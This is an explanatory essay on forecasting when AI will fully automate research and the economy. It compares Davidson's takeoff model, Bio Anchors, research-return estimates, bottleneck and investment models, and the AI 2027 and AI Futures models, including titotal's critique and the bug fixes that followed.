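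Bio Anchors is even more restricted, since Cotra's main forecast fixes the paths of hardware prices and spending. Davidson's forecast is narrower even though it includes more kinds of uncertainty. Sampling Cotra's trends as well would probably increase the difference in width.

#### How much of the change came from feedback

On Open Philanthropy's figures, the median moved ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. Feedback from AI's contribution is the largest single cause, at six years. Letting AI think for longer instead of using a bigger training run brings the median forward by about five years in the best-guess case, and higher spending by about two. These effects overlap, and some delays offset them, so feedback probably explains around half of the move.

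Automation's share of the narrowing is harder to establish. Part of Cotra's right tail exists because spending in Bio Anchors almost stops growing, and Davidson's more generous spending rules would shorten that tail even if AI did no research. Rerunning all 10,000 draws with automation switched off would determine automation's share.

The choice of requirement matters at least as much as the choice of model. The second simulation lowers the median requirement from 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, which moves the median date from 2043 to 2034, or about two years per OOM, as in the matched table. The 10th percentile moves by less than three years and the 80th by 26. Lowering the requirement with the same feedback therefore shortens the right tail far more than it moves the early dates.

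Different inputs also explain why Cotra's updated forecast of 2040 is earlier than Davidson's 2043. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* raises this as a puzzle, because adding feedback to Bio Anchors should make the date earlier. Cotra had moved her forecast partly because Davidson's work persuaded her and partly for other reasons, so the two forecasts no longer share the same inputs. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adapts Cotra's framework to reach a personal forecast in which 2025–2040 is the most likely period. It then adds probability to later dates for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, which neither Bio Anchors nor Davidson's model includes.

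Small changes to the same model can also shift its forecasts. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, compared with 2043 and 2.9 years in Open Philanthropy's summary. Differences of a year or two between such forecasts mean very little.

### The length of takeoff

Davidson's estimates of takeoff changed as he added detail.

| Estimate | Time from 20% to 100% automation |
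|---|---|
| Human investment alone, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment alone, full model | 12 years |
| Human investment and automation, best guess | 5 years |
| Human investment and automation, median of all runs | 3 years |

The simple calculation divides a gap of four orders of magnitude by average growth of half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a takeoff of eight years. In the full model, bottlenecks lengthen this to 12 years, and automation then shortens it to five. Takeoff is shorter still in the median run. Redrawing the inputs made the typical gap smaller, which reduces takeoff to about four years, and in some runs AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which reduces it to about three.

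Across the runs that reach full automation by 2100, the 10–90 interval for takeoff length is 0.8 to 12.5 years. Most takeoffs of less than a year occur when the gap is small and the requirement is low. When the requirement is low, the largest training run uses only a tiny share of the world's chips as takeoff begins, so a developer can cross most of the gap by using a larger share. Takeoffs of more than ten years are hard to get from the model unless full automation needs at least 10^38 FLOP. With the lower range of requirements, the median is 1.7 years and the interval is 0.5 to 6.1 years.

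Takeoff looks slower when Davidson measures it by the automation of AI research instead of the whole economy, with a median of 4.3 years and an interval from 1.6 to 14.6. AI may already do most AI research tasks by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, so takeoff measured by research starts earlier.

Davidson's personal 10–90 interval for takeoff length runs from 0.3 to 20 years, with the same three-year median as his simulation. His interval is wider than the simulation's in both directions, spanning nearly 20 years instead of about 12, because he adjusted for factors missing from the model. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because a sudden jump in ability could carry AI across even a large gap. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general to allow for slow data collection, delays in using AI and the time people need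 to change jobs.

### Arguments for later dates

In *review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter accepts the feedback loop but gives five reasons to expect it to run more slowly. In the most revealing one, Kannegieter argues that rival companies and governments will duplicate one another's research, and that a boom attracts investors who can't tell good research from bad. Changing the model's penalty for duplicated research from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the interactive version's best-guess case. At 0.1, ten times as much research in a year counts as only about 1.3 times as much.

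One commenter found a delay of two or three years with other settings, and objected that many industries have secretive rivals and ignorant investors. Kannegieter conceded much of this but maintained that AI attracts more hype than most fields. A second commenter responded to the point about me-too research that AI systems can share what they learn almost instantly, so a million of them may not behave like a million separate researchers. Whoever is right, it is striking that such a drastic change causes a delay of only five years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that a value near zero removes the explosive growth altogether. Most of the progress toward full automation in this model evidently doesn't depend on explosive growth.

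Kannegieter also expects automation to raise economic output by less than the model assumes, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 rather than Davidson's 2, which would leave less money for research. He agreed, in reply to Davidson, that investment can still rise if AI takes a larger share of a flat economy. Open Philanthropy's summary adds that AI might greatly increase chip production even if it barely affects other industries. Slow output growth is therefore a serious objection to the model's economic forecasts but only a modest one to its predicted dates.

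The argument about data is stronger, because Davidson's model does not model data. Kannegieter worried that AI-written text would fill the internet and degrade the systems trained on it, and that copyright lawsuits would put large collections of books off limits. He accepted that synthetic data, which AI generates for training, could help if it stayed varied and faithful to the real world. Davidson had already acknowledged that data could slow or speed up takeoff.

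His doubts about AI's abstract reasoning have held up worst. He based them on studies of language models from 2022 and 2023, and concluded that AI would remain a tool for most workers until there were one or two breakthroughs. A commenter agreed that larger language models wouldn't be enough, but expected them to help researchers find better designs. On that view, the need for a breakthrough could lead to a sudden jump instead of a delay.

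The last argument is about Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that AI needs. Kannegieter estimated that a Chinese invasion would set AI back by 20 months, and cited a Metaculus forecast of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an average delay of eight months, which is small compared with an interval of several decades. A commenter expected the risk to shrink as the United States built its own chip factories.

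In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an expert reviewer of the draft argues that Davidson underestimated the gap by averaging pieces of evidence that only set lower limits. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two OOMs and another shows that it is at least four, then it is at least four, not the average of three. A wider gap would mean a slower takeoff, but if the requirement for full automation stayed the same, it would also make full automation arrive earlier.

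The reviewer's other technical objection also implies earlier dates. Davidson treats a better algorithm as multiplying the value of computation by a fixed amount, but some algorithms gain more from scale than others. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, had an advantage over an older type of network that grew with computation to the power 0.18. Going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would increase that advantage about 150-fold, or 2.2 OOMs. At two years per OOM, overlooking one such improvement would make the forecast more than four years too late.

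The reviewer also thought a new technique might achieve full automation within the decade, in a way the model could not represent. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 and checking how well it predicted the next ten years of AI progress, to judge how far to trust the model.

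## How strong the feedback is: research returns, bottlenecks and investment

Davidson put the returns to software research at 1.25. If the true figure is below 1, AI doing all of this research on a fixed stock of chips would make slower and slower progress, and his dates would probably be too early. Researchers have since re-examined the evidence for this number. They also disagree about how much the tasks AI can't do will slow progress, and about how long investors can keep buying more chips.

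### Returns to software research

To estimate the returns, researchers usually divide one growth rate by another:

returns = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If research input triples while software becomes nine times as efficient, efficiency has tripled twice for one tripling of input, so the returns to research are 2. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains how forecasters use this ratio to judge whether automated research would set off a *software intelligence explosion*, an acceleration that continues without more chips or human staff.

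The ratio is reliable only when both quantities have grown steadily. If companies start hiring faster, progress takes time to catch up, and measurements made in the meantime underestimate returns.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, then simulated the explosion. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made further estimates in a 2025 article for Epoch AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the earlier estimates with a new one based mainly on the falling cost of running AI.

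The last column of the table gives the result of putting each central value into the simple model with one feedback exponent. The model assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that effective compute starts out growing at 0.5 a year and has four orders of magnitude left to grow. At a constant growth rate, this would take 18 years.

| Estimate | Area of software | Central value | Range | Wait |
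|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | 3–18 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9 years |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 55 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 4 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 8 years |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 14 years |

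Most of the central values are above 1, which suggests that feedback brings the median date forward. But four of the six ranges extend below 1, and spreading probability evenly over Davidson and Houlden's range on a logarithmic scale puts 42% of it below 1. If returns are below 1, AI arrives later than the trend predicts unless companies keep adding people and chips. Uncertainty about returns therefore widens the forecast, mostly by lengthening the right tail.

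The whole range of the estimate for language models is above 1. A forecaster who trusts only that estimate gets waits of 3 to 14 years, so feedback shortens the right tail as well as the median wait.

#### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers disagree most about how fast software has improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several measurements of algorithmic progress and assume that research input has roughly tripled each year, because both staff and computing power for experiments have grown about that fast. Dividing each measurement by that growth gives very different estimates of the returns to research.

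| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small systems | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest systems | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The gap between the first two rows makes it hard to apply past returns to a world with fixed chips. Some algorithms gain more from scale than others, so companies that had stopped building bigger systems would have gained less from those algorithms. Some of what looks like software progress therefore depended on growing hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available training computation.

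The estimate of returns also depends on how research input is measured. Tadepalli counts only staff, who grew about 2.4-fold a year, and estimates returns of 1.07, which implies a slight acceleration. If research input tripled each year because computing power for experiments grew faster than staff, the same rate of progress would imply returns of 0.84, and so a slowdown.

How far software can improve before it reaches its limits is also uncertain. In a discussion of Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of its authors agreed that their simulation should have used a much wider range for this, with more probability on very large explosions. A higher limit mainly changes how far AI goes after it has automated research, and has much less effect on when that happens.

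### Cheaper AI and more versatile AI

Tadepalli objects that a single figure for returns treats quantity and quality as interchangeable, as if a company could replace its best researcher with enough first-year computer science students. The paper therefore separates *efficiency*, the amount of research a unit of computing power can do on tasks AI has mastered, from *capability*, the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

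An acceleration can sustain itself only if AI becomes both cheaper and more versatile fast enough. If AI only becomes cheaper, it soon does plenty of the tasks it can already do, and progress is limited by the tasks people still do. If AI only becomes more versatile, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, leaving less for each.

Each kind of progress has its own returns, and both must exceed 1:

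efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth rate of research input]

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), is another way to express Davidson's bottleneck parameter, ρ. His ρ of −0.5 corresponds to a σ of 2/3. When σ is close to zero, every task is nearly indispensable, and the human share has to shrink faster to sustain an acceleration.

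Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share done by people is shrinking. The method assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. It takes the mix of short and long research tasks from the lengths of METR's own tasks, which implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Software progress alone would therefore cut the human share by about 69% a year.

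That is a continuously compounded rate of 1.16 a year. With a σ of 0.61 and research input growing at 0.86 a year, the capability returns are 1.16 ÷ (0.39 × 0.86), or about 3.5, far above the threshold. The efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, barely above it.

Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency passed in 56% of the draws and capability in 85%, but both passed in only 49%. A forecaster who looked only at efficiency would therefore put slightly too much probability on an explosion and too little on the right tail. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. An explosion occurred in none of the draws where that rate was in the slowest fifth, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth.

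The 49% is the share of draws that pass a test, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The inputs come from different periods, and METR's tasks may be a poor sample of research work. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and assumes that AI never automates all research. If AI becomes better than any person at choosing which ideas to pursue, that appears in the model only as a gain in efficiency.

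#### A test against current systems

Cunningham and colleagues combine the two kinds of progress by using Epoch AI's index of general AI ability. On their figures, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a system's score by about 6.5 points. If the returns to research are 1, progress sustains itself only if that gain also makes research effort about 2.7 times as large, or roughly 15% larger per point.

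Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift from a recent Claude model, and the score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate, is only 9% per point when compounded over 16 points.

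This test depends on the same uncertain measurement of algorithmic progress as the others. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the returns are 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated gain of 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the latest point on the index probably adds more than the first did.

### Tasks that AI can't do

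The next table shows how strongly σ affects the feedback. In this example, AI can do half of all research tasks, people do the rest, and research effort is 1 without AI. The "extra gain" is how much research effort rises when AI becomes another 1% more efficient.

| AI's work per task compared with people's | Research effort if σ is 2/3 | Extra gain | Research effort if σ is 0.3 | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
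| Equal | 2.0 | 0.50% | 2.0 | 0.50% |
| 10 times as much | 4.6 | 0.24% | 2.7 | 0.005% |
| 100 times as much | 6.6 | 0.09% | 2.7 | Almost zero |

With returns of 1.25, the extra gain must exceed 0.8% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. The gain never exceeds that in this table, and it shrinks as AI improves. Acceleration can continue only if AI keeps taking over new tasks, and AI must do so much sooner when σ is 0.3.

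Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the remaining tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as the weakest one. They use a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy. Suppose AI does an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of economic output. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) = 1.19

Unlimited cognitive work would therefore make the economy only 19% larger (the paper rounds this to 18%). This assumes that the displaced workers do no other work. If all the resources that produced that third of output could move to the remaining tasks, the gain would be about 78%, which is still modest.

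Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy that automates both ordinary work and research. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth rises only from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075. In their faster case, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some of the tasks. The feedback in this case is about twice as strong as an explosion requires, yet the explosion takes some 40 years. We can therefore infer little about when an explosion would happen from knowing that the feedback is strong enough to cause one. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come late because the economy must first automate the vast majority of its weak links.

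Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in the fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. The disagreement is largely about how fast tasks are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's two cases, people's share of tasks initially shrinks by 1.7% or 4% a year, compared with 69% in Tadepalli's estimate for AI research.

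Neither figure suits a forecast of full automation very well. Jones and Tonetti model an economy that funds research out of general output, so research is automated at the same pace as everything else. In practice, AI companies can automate their own research long before work such as teaching kindergarten is automated. Tadepalli's figure is for tasks that are unusually tidy and easy to check, and some of the remaining research tasks may be much harder to automate than their length suggests.

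AI could speed up its own development without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. An AI may get very good at optimising code, because a computer can check the result, while still lacking the data to learn messier jobs. In that case AI research would be automated earlier but full automation would still come late, so a forecaster can't date full automation by adding a short, fixed takeoff period to the date of automated AI research.

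Strong bottlenecks delay the median and make progress depend more on growth in human effort and chips. Uncertainty about their strength lengthens the right tail most, because weak bottlenecks can shorten an already short forecast by only a few years, while a single set of tasks that is hard to automate can delay full automation for decades.

#### Feedback between industries

A bottleneck in one field matters less if progress in other fields helps to remove it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research fields in which progress in each can raise productivity in the others. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

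Feedback between fields can make them accelerate together even when neither would accelerate alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software improvement by 0.8%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up further chip improvement by 0.7%. These figures fall short of 1% by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, so neither field would accelerate by itself. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in either field also speeds up the other by 0.3%. The two fields accelerate together if the product of these cross-effects is greater than the product of the two shortfalls. The cross-effects multiply to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the shortfalls to 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the fields accelerate.

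Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5% of the work in other fields is. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's forecast again differs on this point.

The network makes a permanent slowdown less likely, because an explosion no longer requires returns above 1 in software. This reduces the probability at the far end of the right tail. It has less effect on the median, because new chip factories and power plants take years to build, and an explosion has to wait for them unless software's own feedback is strong enough.

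### Computing power for experiments

Even an AI that can do every research task has to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

Past data can't easily show how much a chip shortage would slow automated research, because companies increased staff and chips together. The table compares three rules for combining staff and chips.

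| How researchers and chips combine | Progress if both triple | Progress if researchers rise tenfold and chips stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | 3 times | 5.5 times |
| Each can partly replace the other | 3 times | 3.2 times |
| Research needs them in fixed proportions | 3 times | No change |

All three rules fit a history in which both inputs tripled, but they give very different forecasts for automated research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to distinguish between the rules using changes in the relative price of labour and chips. Their estimates, which Tadepalli uses, range from fixed proportions to fairly easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

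This problem illustrates the title of Ho and Whitfill's article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI company could randomly assign its teams different numbers of researchers and amounts of computing power, then compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both, although they may not know.

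Eth and Davidson expect the constraint to loosen as AI improves. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. That helps only if the experiments don't have to grow. If ideas that work in small systems often fail in large ones, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest systems, which may keep getting bigger. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments must grow.

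A chip shortage is probably the bottleneck that would bring an endogenous forecast closest to an extrapolation, because software progress would then follow growth in hardware and spending. An explosion would be less likely, but a collapse in investment would slow progress more.

### Spending chosen by expected returns

In Davidson's model, spending rises by a rule once AI becomes impressive. Epoch AI's GATE model instead has a planner who maximises the present value of everything people will consume by choosing how much to spend on chips, factories, data centres and research.

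GATE applies the semi-endogenous equation separately to software efficiency and to FLOP per dollar, each with its own research spending. Together with spending on chips, these determine how much effective compute is available. More compute for training lets AI do new tasks, and more compute for running it lets it do more work on each one. This raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase.

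The main outputs are yearly paths for automation, economic output, consumption, investment, and the division of computing power between training and running AI. Users can vary the assumptions about returns to research, hardware limits, the training requirement, the cost of rapid expansion, and how easily AI's work replaces people's. Each set of assumptions gives its own path, so a forecaster who wants a distribution of dates has to supply probabilities for the assumptions.

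GATE's standard version probably overestimates investment, because its planner knows in advance how much computation automation will require and counts benefits to everyone. Suppose a $1 trillion project has a one-in-five chance of adding $10 trillion to world output. The expected gain is $2 trillion, so the planner goes ahead. A company that could keep only a tenth of the gain would expect $0.2 trillion and turn the project down.

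Epoch AI offers two optional changes to address these problems. One makes the planner ignore part of the wider benefit of research, so it invests too little. The other makes investors uncertain about how much computation is needed for automation, and they revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation compared with the standard version.

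GATE also makes it costly to expand too quickly. A company that builds ten data centres at once may pay more for each than if it built one a year, because the projects compete for the same builders, chips and electrical equipment. Higher expected profits lead companies to build sooner, but the extra cost leads them to spread construction over time.

#### What happens when spending slows

The GATE equation can also show how much of past progress depends on rising budgets. The next table uses invented starting values and leaves out help from AI. It assumes that software efficiency now triples each year, the returns to software research are 1, and FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Research and training budgets grow at the same rate.

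| Growth of budgets | Software efficiency after five years | Training budget after five years | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple each year | 243 times | 243 times | 5.4 OOMs |
| Double each year | 50 times | 32 times | 3.8 OOMs |
| 30% a year | 12 times | 3.7 times | 2.3 OOMs |
| No growth | 6.5 times | Unchanged | 1.4 OOMs |

If the company's budget stays flat, progress over five years falls from 5.4 orders of magnitude to 1.4, because the company can't afford larger training runs and its research yields fewer improvements. By the fifth year, software efficiency is growing at only about 18% a year. To keep efficiency tripling without more money, AI would have to triple the effective research effort every year.

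Hardware progress slows more gradually because the returns to hardware research are higher. If those returns are 5, as Davidson estimates, and FLOP per dollar initially grows 25% a year, it would still be growing about 20% a year after five years of flat research budgets.

Budgets can't triple each year for long. Starting from $500 billion, they would pass $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, in less than five years. Cunningham and colleagues discuss the possibility that developers "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy doesn't grow fast enough to support further investment in AI. They say a lack of electricity or capital could also limit the growth of computing power, and note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

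A ceiling does little harm to a forecast with a low requirement and enormous harm to one with a high requirement. Suppose budgets triple for three years and then stop growing, with the other assumptions in the table unchanged:

| Distance to the requirement | Budgets keep tripling | Budgets stop growing after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 OOMs | 3.7 years | 5.1 years |
| 8 OOMs | 7.4 years | 30 years |

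The same uncertainty about the requirement produces a spread of less than four years in one case and 25 years in the other. So an endogenous model with a realistic limit on investment can have a longer right tail than an extrapolation from recent years. It won't necessarily have a longer tail than Bio Anchors, because Cotra already assumed a severe slowdown in spending.

#### When better AI pays for more chips

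AI could raise the ceiling by attracting more investment. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect to their test, so software progress no longer has to sustain an acceleration alone. Acceleration requires a total feedback of 1. At the 9% gain per point, software supplies about 0.56, so investment must supply the other 0.44. Since 2.7 times as much training computation also adds 6.5 points to the index, a one-point improvement would have to increase the money available for AI by about 7%. This simple version ignores the extra data and experiments that the money could buy. Including them would lower the figure.

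A 7% response is not implausible for a single company, because a slightly better system can win many customers. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. But customers that one company takes from another don't add to the industry's total revenue. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that outside investors fund most of the companies' spending. Spending can therefore be much higher than revenue while investors are optimistic, and can fall even if the technology is still improving.

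The median date moves earlier if investment responds strongly to AI's success, and later if power, capital or confidence runs short. Uncertainty about which will happen widens the forecast in both directions, especially if low training requirements tend to come with fast-growing investment, as Davidson assumed.

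## Adding feedback to measured trends in AI ability

Bio Anchors and Davidson's model both rest on a guess, drawn largely from the human brain, about how much effective compute advanced AI requires. Since 2025, forecasters have been able to estimate the requirement by extending a measured trend in what AI can do instead, and then use a model of research to work out when a company will meet it. The AI Futures Project has taken this approach furthest. When the group modelled the feedback more carefully, it forecast a date five years later than before, even though adding feedback to a trend might be expected to bring the date forward.

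### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over an AI company's coding in 2027 and then speeds up research dramatically. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind that date, which predicts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

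The simpler of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, with a horizon that doubles every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, while Lifland thought ten years. Both gave 40–45% probability to a *superexponential* trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how much this matters, using central values and 2,000 working hours per year.

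| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Wait if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Ten years | 16 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |

The 80-fold disagreement about the requirement shifts the forecast by more than two years under a steady trend, but by less than eight months under the accelerating one. As in the simple model with one feedback exponent, the requirement matters little to a forecaster who is sure of acceleration.

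These waits leave out the time needed to make the coder fast and cheap enough. They also leave out AI's help with research, which the full model adds. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this method, with a 10th–90th percentile interval of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

Their second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for features of real work that the benchmark lacks, such as large codebases and vague instructions. Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027, but three professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method and got 2032, with an interval from 2026 to after 2050. Much of the result evidently came from personal estimates of things the trend doesn't measure.

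#### titotal's critique

The best-known criticism came from a physicist who writes as titotal. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of it and rejects the rest.

titotal pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches an infinite horizon on a date that doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes gives the same date. Lifland replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. That is a reasonable defence of the curve. But it leaves the date of the infinite horizon resting on two estimates, the present doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten,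 and the data say little about the second.

titotal also drew several curves through the same data, with very different futures. The AI Futures Project agreed that the data allow this, and defended acceleration mainly on conceptual grounds. Besides the argument that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, Lifland argued that long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes more specialised knowledge. Going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes better planning and error correction, which an AI can reuse. Lifland's guesses about difficulty implied that each doubling needs 7% less effective compute than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years. He settled on 8% for the next model, while acknowledging that the evidence was thin.

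The most damaging discovery was a bug in the model's feedback calculation. Lifland's central estimates were that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. The extra speed, which goes from 0.1 to 7.5, was supposed to grow by a constant factor, so that research at the halfway point would be 1.87 times as fast as without AI. The code instead applied a constant factor to the total speed, which made research 3.06 times as fast at that point.

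titotal had noticed that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards, and the bug explains much of this. Going back as far as the halfway point lies ahead, the faulty rule gives a research speed of 0.4, as if researchers had worked at less than half their normal pace before they had AI. The intended rule gives 1.01.

Fixing the bug delayed the median by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The critique was therefore a good reason to trust the original date much less, although a 30% chance was still a serious possibility.

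### A measured requirement and a modelled pace

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model uses METR's trend to convert that horizon into an amount of effective compute. It then calculates when the leading company will reach that amount. The company's chips and human staff follow preset paths, but its software progress depends on how much AI helps.

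The second stage is about *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI does the coding, a company can set up experiments much faster, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on, so further gains come increasingly from choosing better experiments. This stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the company's best researcher and AI can do all the research.

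In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Along the way it reaches *superintelligence*, which the group defines as exceeding the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best people exceed the median professional.

The speed of this stage depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If r is the returns to research, counting only improvements in taste, each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes

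2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With Lifland's median estimates, r is about 0.79, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The AI 2027 model had used an r above 1.5, which made each doubling about 30% shorter. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 26 years in the first case and just over three in the second.

Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the others, takeoff can still be fairly quick, because the company keeps adding chips and AI keeps getting better at coding. The growing supply of chips appears to be the main reason the new model gives less probability than the old one to both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

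### Five years later

With median estimates, the AI 2027 time-horizon model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The AI Futures Model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly about the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
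| Computing power for experiments added as an input | 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay came from accounting for diminishing returns, which the old model had overlooked. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast forever. But in Davidson's research equation, most of the increase in the growth rate fades within a few years. The rest of the delay came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The bug accounted for about half of that reduction, and an optimistic rule for filling in the intermediate values accounted for the rest.

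The group therefore judges that its old forecast was too early, largely because the feedback in it was too strong. Adding feedback to a model can make it less accurate if the feedback is modeled crudely.

The group later corrected another error that had made its forecast dates too early. When estimating how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes, it had assumed that AI wasn't yet speeding up research. This double-counting problem affects any trend measured while AI is already doing so.

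Suppose, for example, that the horizon doubles three times a year while effective compute grows by 1.0 OOM a year, of which AI's help contributes 0.2. Each doubling then takes a third of an OOM. A modeller who ignores AI's help would divide 0.8 by three and get 0.27, which underestimates the effective compute needed for ten doublings by 0.67 OOMs. If the modeller then includes AI's help when forecasting growth, the predicted date will be eight months too early.

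### The shape of the trend

The forecast date also depends heavily on whether the horizon trend would accelerate even without AI's help with research. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, tested this with his own estimates in December 2025. Replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential delayed his forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he kept the exponential but used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

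The effect is larger still under a wider range of assumptions. Kwa's research note for METR finds that changing how much easier or harder each doubling gets can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Uncertainty about that one number could give the forecast a long right tail even if everything else in the model were known.

Kwa therefore built a model without time horizons, using eight parameters instead of 33. It relates f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, directly to effective compute:

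f ÷ (1 − f) = (effective compute ÷ E)^v

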